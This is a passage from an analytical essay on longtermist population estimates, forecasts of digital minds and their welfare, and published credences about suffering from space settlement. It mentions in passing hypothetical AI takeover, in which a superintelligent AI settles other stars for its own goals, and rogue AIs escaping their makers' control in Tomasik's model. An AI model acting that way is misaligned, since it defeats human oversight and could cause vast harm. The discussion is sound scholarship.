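Newberry's estimates for space also start from energy. The Sun's total output is about two billion times what reaches Earth, and scaling up Earth's population by the same factor gives about 2 × 10¹⁹ biological humans in the Solar System. Newberry assumes this population lasts 2.5 billion years, midway between a million years and the five billion that the Sun has left, which gives about 10²⁷ lives. For digital minds, Newberry assumes 1% of the Sun's output and 20 watts per mind, enough for roughly 10²³ minds at a time.

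Newberry scales the Solar System estimates up to the galaxy by multiplying them by the number of stars in the galaxy, at least 10¹¹. The estimate for digital minds correctly rises from 10²³ to 10³⁴. The estimate for biological humans should rise from 10¹⁹ to 10³⁰, but Newberry reports 10²⁵. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) repeats the 10²⁵ in a table taken from Newberry. Correcting the multiplication raises the biological total for the Milky Way from 10³⁶ to about 10⁴¹ lives, and raises the biological total for all reachable galaxies by the same factor of 100,000.

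The table gives the published totals. The last three rows are expected numbers, and the rest are capacities. "Per century" marks the two figures that Bostrom gave as rates.

| Estimate | Region | Kind of mind | Duration | Lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newberry | Earth | Biological | 1 million years | 10¹⁴ |
| Bostrom 2013 | Earth | Biological | 1 billion years | 10¹⁶ |
| Newberry | Earth | Digital | 1 million years | 10¹⁸ |
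| Newberry | Solar System | Biological | 2.5 billion years | 10²⁷ |
| Newberry | Solar System | Digital | 2.5 billion years | 10³⁰ |
| Newberry | Milky Way | Biological | Trillions of years | 10³⁶ (corrected: 10⁴¹) |
| Newberry | Milky Way | Digital | Trillions of years | 10⁴⁵ |
| Bostrom 2003 | Virgo Supercluster | Biological | Per century | 10²³ |
| Bostrom 2003 | Virgo Supercluster | Digital | Per century | 10³⁸ |
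| Bostrom 2014 | Reachable stars | Biological | 1 billion years | 10³⁵ |
| Bostrom 2014 | Reachable stars | Digital | 30 billion years | 10⁵⁸ |
| Newberry | Reachable galaxies | Biological | Trillions of years | 10⁴⁵ (corrected: 10⁵⁰) |
| Newberry | Reachable galaxies | Digital | Trillions of years | 10⁵⁴ |
| Greaves and MacAskill, restricted | Earth | Biological | 1 million years | 10¹⁴ |
| Greaves and MacAskill, low | Up to the Solar System | Biological | Varies | 10¹⁸ |
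| Greaves and MacAskill, main | Any | Both | Varies | 10²⁴ or more |

### Capacity and expected population

A physical capacity is the number of minds that a region's energy could support if someone used it for that purpose. An expected population, like expected suffering, is an average over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Newberry notes that Bostrom's figures estimate how many people could exist, and that nobody had previously made a serious attempt to estimate the expected number.

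Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is at least 10²⁴. They also use a low estimate of 10¹⁸, which corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of filling the Solar System with biological humans, and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ for people who rule out both space settlement and digital minds. They mainly argue that a small chance of a huge population raises the expected number much more than doubt about the future lowers it. If the baseline is ten billion lives per century for one million years, a 50% chance of no future beings halves the expected number, while a 1% chance of a trillion lives per century for 100 million years multiplies it by about 100.

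*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* concludes from this reasoning that nearly all the expected value or disvalue of a future with humanity comes from scenarios in which people or their successors settle space.

The same reasoning casts doubt on Newberry's headline figure of 10³⁰ expected lives. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a Milky Way full of digital minds would by itself add 10³³. Newberry also describes a sceptic who assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance to the Solar System, no chance to anything beyond it, and a trillionth of all resources to digital minds. Newberry says this person should still expect 10²⁸ lives, but the inputs multiply to about 10²³, with digital minds adding only a tenth of a percent.

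In practice, an expected population mostly reflects the probability its author assigns to the largest scenario, which can't be worked out from the physics of starlight. Two people who agree about all the physics, and who both think settling the galaxy is very unlikely, can reach expected populations that differ by a factor of a billion if one puts the probability at one in a thousand and the other at one in a trillion.

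### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such large populations are much less likely than these calculations suggest, and that efforts to prevent extinction are therefore worth much less.

The first mistake concerns cumulative risk. Bostrom multiplied 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth by a reduction in extinction risk of one in a hundred million, and got the equivalent of saving 100 million lives. But those 10¹⁶ lives exist only if humanity survives for ten million centuries. If the risk of extinction is r per century, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)ᴺ. For this chance to reach one in a hundred million, r has to be below about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). Several longtermists put the risk this century at 15–20%, around a hundred thousand times higher. Reducing cumulative risk by one in a hundred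 million therefore requires an enormous reduction in the risk per century, most of it in centuries over which people today have little control.

The second mistake is to ignore background risk, meaning all the other dangers that remain after people have dealt with one of them. With a constant risk r per century and no other limit on how long humanity lasts, the expected number of further centuries is (1 − r)/r. That is 4 centuries if r is 20%, 99 if it is 1%, and 999 if it is 0.1%. Thorstad multiplies the carrying capacities by these much shorter durations, even granting that each region is full from the start:

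| Scenario | Original total | 0.1% risk per century | 1% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 10¹³ | 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10²² | 10²¹ | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10²⁸ | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁵ |

Assumptions about background risk can greatly change how cost-effective a policy looks. One published model estimates that spending $250 billion to cut the risk of an extinction-level pandemic by 1% would cost $31 to $1,600 per year of life saved. With a background risk of 20% per century, Thorstad gets $12,500 to $625,000. If the spending reduces the risk only in this century, the cost is $60,000 to $3.1 million. Thorstad points out the odd implication that the more dangerous the world is overall, the less valuable it is to remove any one danger, because something else will probably end humanity soon anyway.

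The third mistake is to assume that populations grow to fill the available space. Women worldwide had more than five children each on average in 1965 and now have about 2.3, and in many rich countries the number is well below two. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the world average settles at 1.66, another 20 to 30 billion people would be born. At that rate, each generation is about 17% smaller than the one before, so if the first has 4 billion births, that generation and all later ones add up to about 24 billion.

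Thorstad makes a similar point about space. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light. If each colony spends a thousand years growing before it sends people to the next star, about five light years away, the frontier advances twenty times more slowly, so the settled sphere has 1/8,000 of the volume at any given date.

### How far the replies succeed

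The main reply to the first two objections is that the risk may not stay constant. Under the Time of Perils hypothesis, humanity faces high risk now but will soon become much safer, permanently. If the risk is 20% per century for five centuries and one in a million per century after that, humanity has a 33% chance of surviving the dangerous period and would then expect to last about a million more centuries. The expected duration is therefore more than 300,000 centuries, compared with four if the risk stayed at 20%. Thorstad accepts that the hypothesis would restore the large numbers, but considers it a striking claim that needs much more support than it usually gets.

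The hypothesis can matter even if it is improbable. Someone who is 99% confident that the risk will stay at 20% per century, and gives a 1% chance that it will be one in a million from now on, should expect about 10,000 centuries. Greaves and MacAskill's point about asymmetry applies to risk levels as much as to populations. Thorstad's table is correct for each risk level in it, but it doesn't give the population that someone unsure of the risk level should expect.

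One reply to the demographic argument is that groups with many children will make up a growing share of humanity. Another is that automation will make raising children easier. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling quickly even in the most fertile groups and that children only partly inherit their parents' preferences. Washing machines and shorter working hours haven't reversed the decline either. These points make a quick recovery look doubtful, but they are weaker evidence about the next ten thousand years, because the figure of 20 to 30 billion requires birth rates to stay below replacement until almost nobody is left. Still, the argument shows that a carrying capacity is a poor forecast of how many people there will be.

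None of this demography covers digital minds, which Thorstad leaves out of the calculations. Thorstad observes that digital populations programmed to value expansion may be far more likely than humans to fill a large part of the available space. (Forecasts up to 2050 depend more on what people will use such systems for than on how much starlight there is.)

Thorstad's numbers are also hard to apply to suffering because the models treat every existential catastrophe as human extinction, with nobody left to count afterwards. Greaves and MacAskill describe another kind of catastrophe, in which a superintelligent AI takes over and settles other star systems to pursue its own goals, perhaps with a huge workforce of AI systems that may have moral status. If humanity faces a 20% risk per century and half of all catastrophes are takeovers like this, human civilisation can expect only four more centuries,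 but there is about a 50% chance that a vast AI population eventually succeeds it. High background risk therefore lowers the expected number of humans, but not necessarily the expected number of beings who can suffer.

### The share who suffer

None of the population figures includes an estimate of how many of these beings would suffer. In the 2014 passage, Bostrom stipulates that the emulated people live rich and happy lives, compares the happiness of each life to one teardrop of joy, and adds that it is important to make sure they really are tears of joy. Greaves and MacAskill assume that lives are clearly good on average when they calculate the value of preventing extinction. The population calculations would be the same if these lives were miserable.

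The energy of 10²⁰ stars limits the number of miserable beings as much as the number of happy ones, although some writers dispute whether intense happiness and intense suffering require the same energy. If a billionth of Bostrom's 10³⁵ biological lives were miserable, there would be 10²⁶ miserable lives, nearly a quadrillion for every human who has ever lived. The billionth is an invented figure, and a capacity of 10³⁵ lives is equally compatible with none of them being miserable and with all of them being miserable.

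The share may also depend on why the population grew so large. A digital population that expanded because its designers valued expansion could have very different lives from one that grew because people wanted children, so multiplying a share estimated for one by the capacity of the other would be a mistake.

Counting only human-like minds could also leave out most of the beings that suffer. If settlers gave each of Bostrom's 10¹⁹ habitable planets an ecosystem like Earth's, with at least 10¹³ fish, then 10²⁸ people and at least 10³² fish would be alive at any time, or at least ten thousand fish per person. The estimate of 10³⁵ human lives doesn't include these fish.

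## Forecasts of digital minds and their welfare in the coming decades

Forecasts for this century are far smaller than the cosmic totals. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad asked their 67 participants when digital minds will exist, how quickly their numbers will grow and whether their lives will be good. Shiller estimated how many AI systems with mind-like traits people will use each year up to 2050.

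### When the first digital minds might exist

Caviola and Saad recruited participants through research groups on digital minds, academic networks, AI policy organisations and professional contacts. They also wrote to people who had published on consciousness and AI welfare. The 67 participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The remaining four claimed no specific expertise.

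The median participant put the probability that digital minds are possible in principle at 90%, and the probability that someone will ever create one at 73%. Among participants who explained their answers, by far the most common obstacle mentioned was a catastrophe that ends or cripples civilisation first. The chance of such a catastrophe adds up over time, so it lowers the forecasts for later years most. These participants would presumably give higher figures if asked to assume that no catastrophe happens.

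*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that put a similar question to two larger groups, 582 AI researchers who had published in leading journals or at leading conferences and 825 US adults. The table gives each group's median probability that such systems will exist by a given year.

| By | The 67 experts | AI researchers | US adults |
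|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | – | – |
| 2034 | – | 25% | 30% |
| 2040 | 40% | – | – |
| 2050 | 50% | – | – |
| 2100 | 65% | 70% | 60% |

Dreksler and colleagues asked other respondents for the year by which the probability of AI having subjective experience would reach a given level. The median year for a 50% probability was 2050 in both groups, which matches the 67 experts' forecast. For 90%, the AI researchers' median was 2100, although researchers who were asked directly about 2100 gave a probability of only 70%. Respondents who had to name a year could not answer "never", which may have made their dates too early. When asked separately, researchers gave a median probability of 10% that AI will never have subjective experience, and the public gave 25%. The averages were higher, at 29% and 37%, because some respondents thought "never" very likely.

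Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds plausible or important. Most participants reported some connection to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible), the online forum LessWrong or AI safety. Caviola and Saad can't tell whether people join these communities because they already take digital minds seriously, whether the communities amplify such views, or whether people become more concerned for good reasons as they study the subject.

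The larger survey is a partial check on this bias, because its invitations to AI researchers mentioned AI but not subjective experience, though only 6.2% of the researchers invited took part. The bias may still have mattered even though the two surveys produced similar dates, because they used different definitions. Dreksler and colleagues asked about AI systems with any subjective experience, whereas the 67 experts considered only minds with a welfare capacity at least roughly equal to a human's. Fewer systems would meet the stricter definition, so equal probabilities mean that the experts were probably more confident. Their definition also included simulated brains, which could explain a little of the difference.

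Answers also differed between groups in the expert survey. The median probability of digital minds by 2040 was about 50% among both the digital minds researchers and the AI specialists, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the professional forecasters. The survey included only seven forecasters, too few to rely on, but the pattern is what one would expect if people who work on digital minds or AI are unusually confident that digital minds will be created.

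A more recent survey of people interested in consciousness found less confidence that future AI will be conscious. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports that Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers received 247 responses from people recruited through two consciousness conferences in 2025. When asked which groups contain some conscious members, 39% selected future AI systems and 6% selected current ones. The question had no option for people who were unsure. If respondents selected a group only when they thought it more likely than not to include conscious members, most of them gave future AI less than a 50% chance of including any. By contrast, 58 of the 66 experts who answered Caviola and Saad's question gave at least a 50% chance that someone will create a digital mind.

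The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long gave a far lower figure for 2030, 0.1%, which one of the 67 experts used as a starting point. Sebo and Long intended it as a lower bound that sceptics could accept, and wrote that the real chance was much higher.

### How fast their numbers could grow

Caviola and Saad told participants to answer the questions about growth and welfare as if the first digital mind were a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median participant gave a 40% chance that any digital mind will exist by then, so the answers describe a scenario that this participant thought would probably not happen.

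The survey's questionnaire, *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* (2025), defines a takeoff as a transition to a world in which digital minds together have significant welfare capacity. Participants estimated how long after the first digital mind it would take for all of them together to match the welfare capacity of a given number of humans:

| Equivalent number of humans | Median | Average, leaving out "never" |
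|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 13 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 498 years |

The averages are so much higher because a few participants expected growth to take hundreds or even thousands of years.

Participants who expected rapid growth pointed out that the computers used to train the first digital mind could then run many copies of it. Copying takes few resources, and some digital minds might want to copy themselves. Others thought that shortages of energy or capital, weak demand or government bans could slow growth. One participant noted that the survey's assumption makes fast growth more likely, because if people create a digital mind by 2040, digital minds are presumably easy to make, and whatever led to the first one will soon lead to more.

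These forecasts are only about welfare capacity, so they leave open whether the minds would be happy or miserable.

### Whether their lives would be good or bad

Of the survey's 67 participants, 52 rated the net welfare, in expectation, of all the digital minds that exist ten years after the first one. The scale ran from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). The median was 5 and the average was 4.4, so the group leaned slightly positive. A fifth of the respondents, about ten people, expected net welfare to be negative.

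This 20% is a share of respondents, not a probability that digital minds will have bad lives on balance. Each answer concerns an expected value, and two invented respondents show the difference:

- One sees a 60% chance of an outcome worth +10 and a 40% chance of one worth −5. The expected value is +4, so this person answers "positive" despite a 40% chance of a negative outcome.
- The other sees a 90% chance of +1 and a 10% chance of −100. The expected value is −9.1, so this person answers "negative" although a negative outcome has only a 10% chance.

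The survey's 20% can't be used as the probability of a bad future when calculating expected suffering, because the share of respondents who expect a negative balance can differ greatly from the probability they assign to one. If everyone were like the first respondent, the share would be 0% and the probability 40%. If everyone were like the second, the share would be 100% and the probability 10%.

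Vast suffering could occur even if welfare is positive on balance. Caviola and Saad compare this to human history, which may have been good for humans overall but has included many catastrophes.

Participants who expected positive welfare thought that developers might design digital minds to be happy, or train them so that succeeding at a task felt pleasant. Happier systems might also work and sell better, and digital minds might be able to change the parts of themselves that caused bad experiences. Those who expected negative welfare worried that users would neglect or abuse systems without realising that the systems could feel. Digital minds might have no legal protection and little control over their own lives, and much of their work could be monotonous. Developers who train digital minds only to be useful and obedient might never consider their happiness.

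Developers can deliberately design systems to be happy only if they know, or at least suspect, that those systems can feel. But participants disagreed about how often people would create digital minds on purpose. The median answer was 37%, but one large group expected almost none to be intentional and another expected most or all to be. Participants also expected the public to underestimate digital minds' welfare capacity. Some of the reasons for optimism could still apply if developers create digital minds by accident, since customers might prefer systems that behave as if they were content, though such systems might not feel content.

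The median participant expected 10% of digital minds' welfare to occur before deployment, including during training and safety tests, and the average forecast was 23%. Most expected a small share because companies would run many more copies after training than during it, and because a system may become a digital mind only partway through training. However, some thought the rewards and punishments used in training could cause unusually intense experiences. If deployed systems feel little pleasure or pain, most of the suffering could happen in training, even though training is much shorter.

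Participants also estimated what share of total welfare "super-beneficiaries" would account for ten years after the first digital mind. The survey defined these as digital minds with more than 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. Despite the name, such a mind could be harmed as much as it could benefit. The median estimate was 7.5%, and the most common was zero. Some participants doubted that anyone could build them so soon or would have a commercial reason to. Others thought that extra computing power might not make feelings proportionally stronger, or that comparing welfare between such different minds makes no sense.

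Other participants argued that a digital mind on fast hardware could have many more experiences per hour than a human, and that welfare capacity has no obvious upper limit. A few such minds could account for most of the total capacity. If one digital mind in a thousand had 1,000 times human capacity and the rest had human capacity, that one would have about half of the group's total. Caviola and Saad couldn't tell whether the sceptics had rejected the published arguments for super-beneficiaries or didn't know them, and they consider the question a high priority for research.

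### Counting systems by their traits

Shiller counts systems by observable traits because it is easier to tell which ones look like candidates for moral concern than which ones deserve it. There are five traits:

- goals or desires that stay consistent over time
- a stable and distinctive personality
- the ability to act in a complex physical or digital environment
- the ability to learn and develop
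- general intelligence, creativity or mental flexibility

A system doesn't need all five traits. Each trait scores 1 if it is low, 2 if moderate and 3 if high, and the degree of mindedness is the square of the total score divided by the maximum of 225. A virtual friend scores high on every trait except the third, where it scores moderate, so its total is 14 and its mindedness is 14² / 225 = 0.87. A virtual employee totals 9, which gives 0.36. Shiller squares the total because the traits strengthen each other; for instance, a more intelligent system can be more of an agent.

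The score is not a probability of sentience. A system that is low on every trait totals 5 and still gets 0.11, so it would count for a ninth as much as a system with a perfect score. The main population figures count each qualifying system as one digital mind, without using these scores.

Shiller's first method starts from demand and considers 17 uses, including virtual friends, tutors, robot pets, office workers, researchers, military drones and people in simulated worlds. For each use, a computer model repeatedly draws random values for the date of the first viable product, the number of potential customers, the share who adopt it and how fast that share grows. It also draws the number of units per customer and the fraction of products that would qualify as digital minds.

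Shiller assumes there is a 50% chance that no viable robot pet ever appears, and that otherwise one launches around 2028 to 2032. Shiller also assumes that 5–25% of the world's pet owners are potential customers, that 0.25–2% of these buy a robot pet at first, that this share eventually levels off at 10–30%, and that each buyer has 1.2 robot pets on average.

The second method starts from the supply of computing power. It multiplies the capacity of the world's AI chips by the share that runs digital minds, then divides by the capacity each mind needs. In Shiller's moderate scenario, the chips can perform 3.25 × 10²⁵ operations per second in 2050. If 0.01% of this capacity runs digital minds, 3.25 × 10²¹ operations per second are available for them. If each mind needs about 1.4 × 10¹², as much as Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023, there could be 2.3 billion at once. If each needs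 10¹⁵, one estimate for a human brain, there could be only about 3 million.

Shiller varies all three inputs, which gives estimates for 2050 ranging from about 1,000 to 222 trillion minds. The table compares the two methods' results. Both supply columns assume that a mind needs as much computing power as the small language model, and that digital minds get 0.01% of all computing power in the moderate case and 0.1% in the optimistic one.

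| Year | Demand, median | Demand, expected | Demand, high | Supply, moderate | Supply, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million | 508 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion | 532 million | 14 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 43 billion | 1.7 billion | 113 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion | 2.3 billion | 284 billion |

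Shiller concludes that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. The median estimate of demand for 2030 is only about 5 million, so by that estimate most of the growth to hundreds of millions would have to happen between 2030 and 2035. Shiller also concludes that computing power probably won't be the main limit on the number of digital minds, since chips could run about as many as people are likely to want.

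Shiller calculates total demand by adding up the separate results for each use, which can distort the totals. The high column adds the 97.5th percentiles, as if every use reached its upper limit in the same year. This exaggerates the upper end unless the uses rise and fall together. Adding medians can make the middle of the range too low. For example, if there were ten independent uses, each with a 40% chance of a billion digital minds and a 60% chance of none, the medians would add up to zero, but the median for the total would be four billion.

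### Why the median and the expected number depend on different systems

The social systems that make up most of Shiller's median are likely to exist, but in limited numbers. Virtual friends need little new technology, and companies already sell early versions. But each person has time for only so many friends, so the number of people limits the number of virtual friends.

Work has no such limit, because mathematics or biochemistry could occupy almost any number of artificial researchers, and companies could employ far more artificial workers than there are people. But these systems may never qualify as digital minds, because companies might do the same work with specialised tools that have no lasting goals or personality.

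Suppose there is a 60% chance that no AI workers qualify as digital minds and a 40% chance that five billion do. The median number is zero, but the expected number is two billion. If there will certainly also be half a billion virtual friends, they make up the entire median total, but workers make up four fifths of the expected total. Simulated people are a similar case, because nobody has an obvious need for them but anyone who wanted them could create huge numbers of them.

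The difference grows when Shiller multiplies the number of systems by their hours of activity and their mindedness. A virtual friend is active for about six hours a week, while a virtual researcher runs continuously at ten times human speed and so completes ten subjective years of work every year. The last column below shows the product of Shiller's figures for a single system of each kind.

| System | Subjective hours per year | Mindedness | Weight per system |
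|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual friend | 312 | 0.87 | 270 |
| Robot pet | 1,095 | 0.87 | 950 |
| Virtual employee | 8,760 | 0.36 | 3,200 |
| Simulated person | 8,760 | 0.87 | 7,600 |
| Virtual researcher | 87,600 | 0.36 | 32,000 |

One virtual researcher therefore counts as much as about 116 virtual friends, despite its lower mindedness. With these weights, virtual friends and robot pets account for most of the median total, while researchers, employees and simulated people account for most of the expected total.

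Expected suffering depends on the expected number of digital minds, and an estimate that included only the most likely products would leave out most of that number. But Shiller notes that the systems with the greatest economic potential may be the least likely to count as minds. If artificial researchers are not sentient, much of that expected number would be systems that cannot suffer.

Caviola and Saad's median participant thought that ten years after the first digital mind, only 10% of digital minds would be designed for human-like conversation, although about a third of participants expected a majority to be. The typical answer is closer to Shiller's expected total than to the median.

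### A trillion humans' worth or a few billion systems

The two studies differ greatly on how many digital minds there could be by mid-century. If the first digital mind appears in 2040, the survey's median answer implies a population with the welfare capacity of a trillion humans by 2050. Shiller's high figure for demand in 2050 is 91 billion systems, less than a tenth as many, even though it counts systems whether or not they are sentient.

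The survey's assumption of an early start explains some of the difference. Welfare capacity could also grow faster than the number of minds if each mind runs faster than a human brain or feels more intensely. Several participants also expected advanced AI to speed up economic growth and chip production. Shiller's scenarios for computing power, which are meant as lower bounds, leave out this acceleration.

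Much also depends on how much computing power a mind with human welfare capacity needs. If each mind needed 10¹⁵ operations per second, a trillion minds would need 10²⁷, which is about 30 times the world total in Shiller's moderate scenario for 2050 and about a third of the total in the most optimistic one. If each needed no more than the small language model, a trillion would use only about 4% of the moderate total.

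## Published probabilities and the claims they are about

Very few people have published a probability that bears on whether the far future will contain vast suffering. *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks* (Dickens, 2020) collects public predictions about futures in which civilisation survives but never realises its potential. Dickens knew of only three people who had answered all the relevant questions: Tomasik, Pablo Stafforini and Dickens. A few others had filled in parts of a shared document.

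Tomasik's *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions* gives credences on a few dozen propositions, from free will to climate change. Stafforini and Dickens both worked from Tomasik's list to give their own credences. Stafforini, who by 2020 ranked 16th on the forecasting site Metaculus, answered an earlier version of it. *My beliefs* (2015) explains that he first deleted Tomasik's answers and sorted the rows alphabetically, so that Tomasik's answers would not influence him. He revised his numbers in *My beliefs, updated* (2020). Dickens published a set in 2017.

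There are two other kinds of estimate. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, scored the arguments about whether human expansion into space would be good or bad. Max Daniel's 2017 talk and DiGiovanni's guide, both from the Center on Long-Term Risk, compare the likelihood of s-risks with that of extinction without giving numbers.

| Claim | Who and when | Proposition | Figure | Basis |
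|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering passes a threshold | Daniel, 2017 | An s-risk occurs, compared with extinction caused by AI | "Not much more unlikely" | Both depend on the same technologies |
| Suffering passes a threshold | DiGiovanni, 2023 or later | The worst s-risks occur, compared with human extinction | "Much less likely" | Overall judgement |
| Suffering passes a threshold (a very low one) | Stafforini, 2015 | Settlement leads to more suffering than there was before it | 99%, withdrawn in 2020 | Personal judgement |
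| Settlement causes more suffering than it prevents | Tomasik, 2011, last updated 2019 | The same, if humans or post-humans settle space | About 70% | Comparison of ways it could raise or lower suffering |
| Settlement causes more suffering than it prevents | Tomasik, list | The same, if "human-inspired" settlement happens | 71% in 2015, 72% by 2020 | Personal judgement |
| Net-negative future | Stafforini, 2015 | Suffering exceeds happiness if settlement happens | 1%, withdrawn in 2020 | Personal judgement |
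| Net-negative future | Stafforini, 2020 | The same | 10% | Personal judgement |
| Net-negative future | Dickens, 2017 | The same | 40% | Personal judgement |
| Net-negative future | Tomasik, 2020 | The same, as a typical classical utilitarian would weigh it | Slightly below 50% | Even odds, then small adjustments |
| Net-negative future (partly) | Dickens, 2020 | A long-lasting civilisation turns out bad on balance, or good by only a small margin | 1 in 3 | Personal judgement |
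| Expected value (not expected suffering) | Anthis, 2022 | Human expansion has a highly negative, weakly negative or weakly positive expected value | 30%, 40%, 30% | Share of scoring methods |

On the usual definition, an s-risk involves suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far, and nobody in the table gives a probability for that. Stafforini's 99% comes closest, but it is only the probability that suffering will increase. Nobody estimates the expected amount of suffering either.

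### Tomasik's 70%

Tomasik's figure of about 70% leaves out happiness and any bargains that people worried about suffering might make with people who want to settle space. Tomasik considered the ways settlement could reduce suffering and, for most of them, found a way it could increase suffering at least as much.

Settlers could relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets, in what the philosopher David Pearce calls "cosmic rescue missions", but nobody has found any such animals. If they exist, they may not feel anything we would recognise as suffering, and environmentalists might want settlers to leave them alone. Settlers could also take Earth's animals, which we know can suffer, to planets that have none. Tomasik expects that more planets can support life than already have it, and thinks that scattering small capsules of living material would be easier than sending rescue probes.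 He concedes that making a planet habitable would take at least thousands of years. By then, digital minds that don't need habitable planets may have made the question irrelevant.

His argument from energy is stronger. Life on a planet uses a tiny fraction of its star's light, and a civilisation that captured more of it could run far more computation than biology does now. Suppose settlers ended all suffering on an Earth-like planet and ran computers on the star's whole output, about two billion times what reaches the planet. Suffering around that star would fall only if the computers produced less than a two-billionth as much suffering per unit of energy as life on the planet had produced per unit of sunlight reaching it. Computers that can't feel anything would meet this condition, but they probably wouldn't meet it if even a small share of the computation can suffer.

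Tomasik suggests several reasons why some future computation might involve suffering. Scientists could simulate evolution on many kinds of planet, including all the young animals that die soon after birth. AI systems at war could simulate huge numbers of battles to choose a strategy. Large AI systems might also contain what he calls suffering subroutines, component programs that learn through something like pain.

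Aliens might do all of this too, and humans might persuade them to be kinder. Tomasik thinks humans are probably more empathetic than the average civilisation, partly because of parental instincts and trade, though he notes that people tend to approve of the morals they grew up with. On the other hand, simulations run by humans would more often contain minds like ours, which are more likely to suffer as we do.

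There are also possibilities that nobody has thought of. One common argument for keeping humanity going is that later generations will know more and can stop if they find that spreading through space is bad. Tomasik replies that they may well learn that it is bad and continue anyway. He expects that if people discovered a vast new source of computing power, most would want to use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly.

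He does think some possible discoveries would mostly help. He gives perhaps a 10% chance that, on reflection, he would come to see suffering in large parts of ordinary physics. If so, an advanced civilisation might be able to re-engineer the processes responsible, and most people would agree to this if it took few resources. Such cases are part of the remaining 30%.

These considerations point in a direction, but Tomasik doesn't assign them weights or calculate 70% from them, and 60% or 85% would fit them about as well. His figures have stayed between 70% and 72%, which shows only that his opinion has been stable.

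### If aliens would come instead

The part of Tomasik's case that does involve arithmetic is his comparison with alien settlers, who he assumes would cause twice as much suffering as settlers guided by human values (1 unit against half a unit). Let P be the probability that aliens would come if nobody from Earth settled space, and Q the probability that human values lose control of the settlement that starts from Earth, in which case it is as bad as the aliens'. Expected suffering is then:

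- with settlement from Earth: Q × 1 + (1 − Q) × 0.5
- without it: P × 1

Settlement from Earth is better if P is greater than 0.5 + 0.5Q. With Tomasik's illustrative Q of 50%, the threshold is 75%. The table varies only Q.

| Chance that human values lose control (Q) | Chance of aliens above which settling is better |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 87.5% |
| 100% | Never better |

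Tomasik suspects that 50% is too low for Q, given how often power on Earth has changed hands. If Q is 75%, a person would have to be almost 90% sure of aliens before settlement looked better. Making human values kinder has a limited effect on this threshold. Even if settlement under human control caused no suffering, the threshold at a Q of 50% would still be 50%, because the half of cases without human control would be as bad as before.

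A second version of the model allows a rogue AI (one that has escaped its makers' control) to be better or worse than ordinary aliens, and assumes that alien civilisations lose control to such systems as often as humans do. If Q is 50% and R is the suffering that a rogue AI causes, the threshold becomes (R + 0.5) / (R + 1). It is 50% if rogue AIs cause no suffering, 75% if they cause 1 unit and about 95% if they cause 10. As R rises, rogue AIs account for a larger share of the total suffering whoever settles first, so the kindness of human values matters less.

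The 75% is the chance of aliens at which expected suffering is the same with and without settlement, whereas the 70% is the probability that settlement adds any amount of suffering, so the two figures are not comparable. In the first version of the model, settlement adds suffering whenever no aliens would have come. If aliens would have come, settlement reduces suffering when human values keep control and makes no difference when they lose it. If P is 60% and Q is 50%, settlement has a 40% chance of adding suffering, a 30% chance of reducing it and a 30% chance of making no difference. Settlement is therefore less likely than not to add suffering, yet expected suffering is higher with it (0.75 units) than without it (0.6).

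The model alone gives a 70% chance that settlement adds suffering only if the chance of aliens is 30%. Tomasik didn't derive his figure this way, but the two are compatible. His list gives 67% to the Rare Earth hypothesis, that we see no aliens because the conditions for complex life are rare.

The model also has limits that Tomasik partly acknowledges. It assumes that human values are better than alien ones, though he thinks the reverse is possible because human-like minds may suffer more in ways we care about. It assumes that either one civilisation settles the whole region or nobody does. If nobody does, the model counts no suffering, which leaves out any wild animals already there.

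### One phrase, three propositions

In 2015, Tomasik's list included the claim "Human-inspired colonization of space will cause net suffering if it happens". Tomasik gave it a probability of 71% and Stafforini gave it 1%.

Stafforini was puzzled by the gap. He had taken "net suffering" to mean more suffering than happiness, which he considered very unlikely, mainly because the agents shaping the future would strongly prefer happiness. He then guessed that Tomasik might have meant more suffering than before settlement, and gave that a probability of 99%.

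The question was still being misunderstood five years later. Dickens's essay listed 72%, 1% and 40% side by side as three answers to the same question. In September 2020, Tomasik commented on the essay that he had worded the question badly and had since changed it to ask whether settlement will cause more suffering than it prevents. He asked how Dickens had understood it. Dickens, like Stafforini at first, had read it as asking about the balance of happiness and suffering.

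Tomasik then estimated the chance that settlement creates more suffering than happiness, which is what the other two thought they were estimating. Weighing happiness and suffering as a typical classical utilitarian would, he might put it slightly below 50%. He started from even odds because it is unclear whether a random collection of minds contains more happiness or more suffering. Some futures might be altruistic, or equal enough that people who only look after themselves are mostly happy. In many others, a powerful few might oppress everyone else, as they often have in the past, or most sentient beings might be ignored, as animals largely are now.

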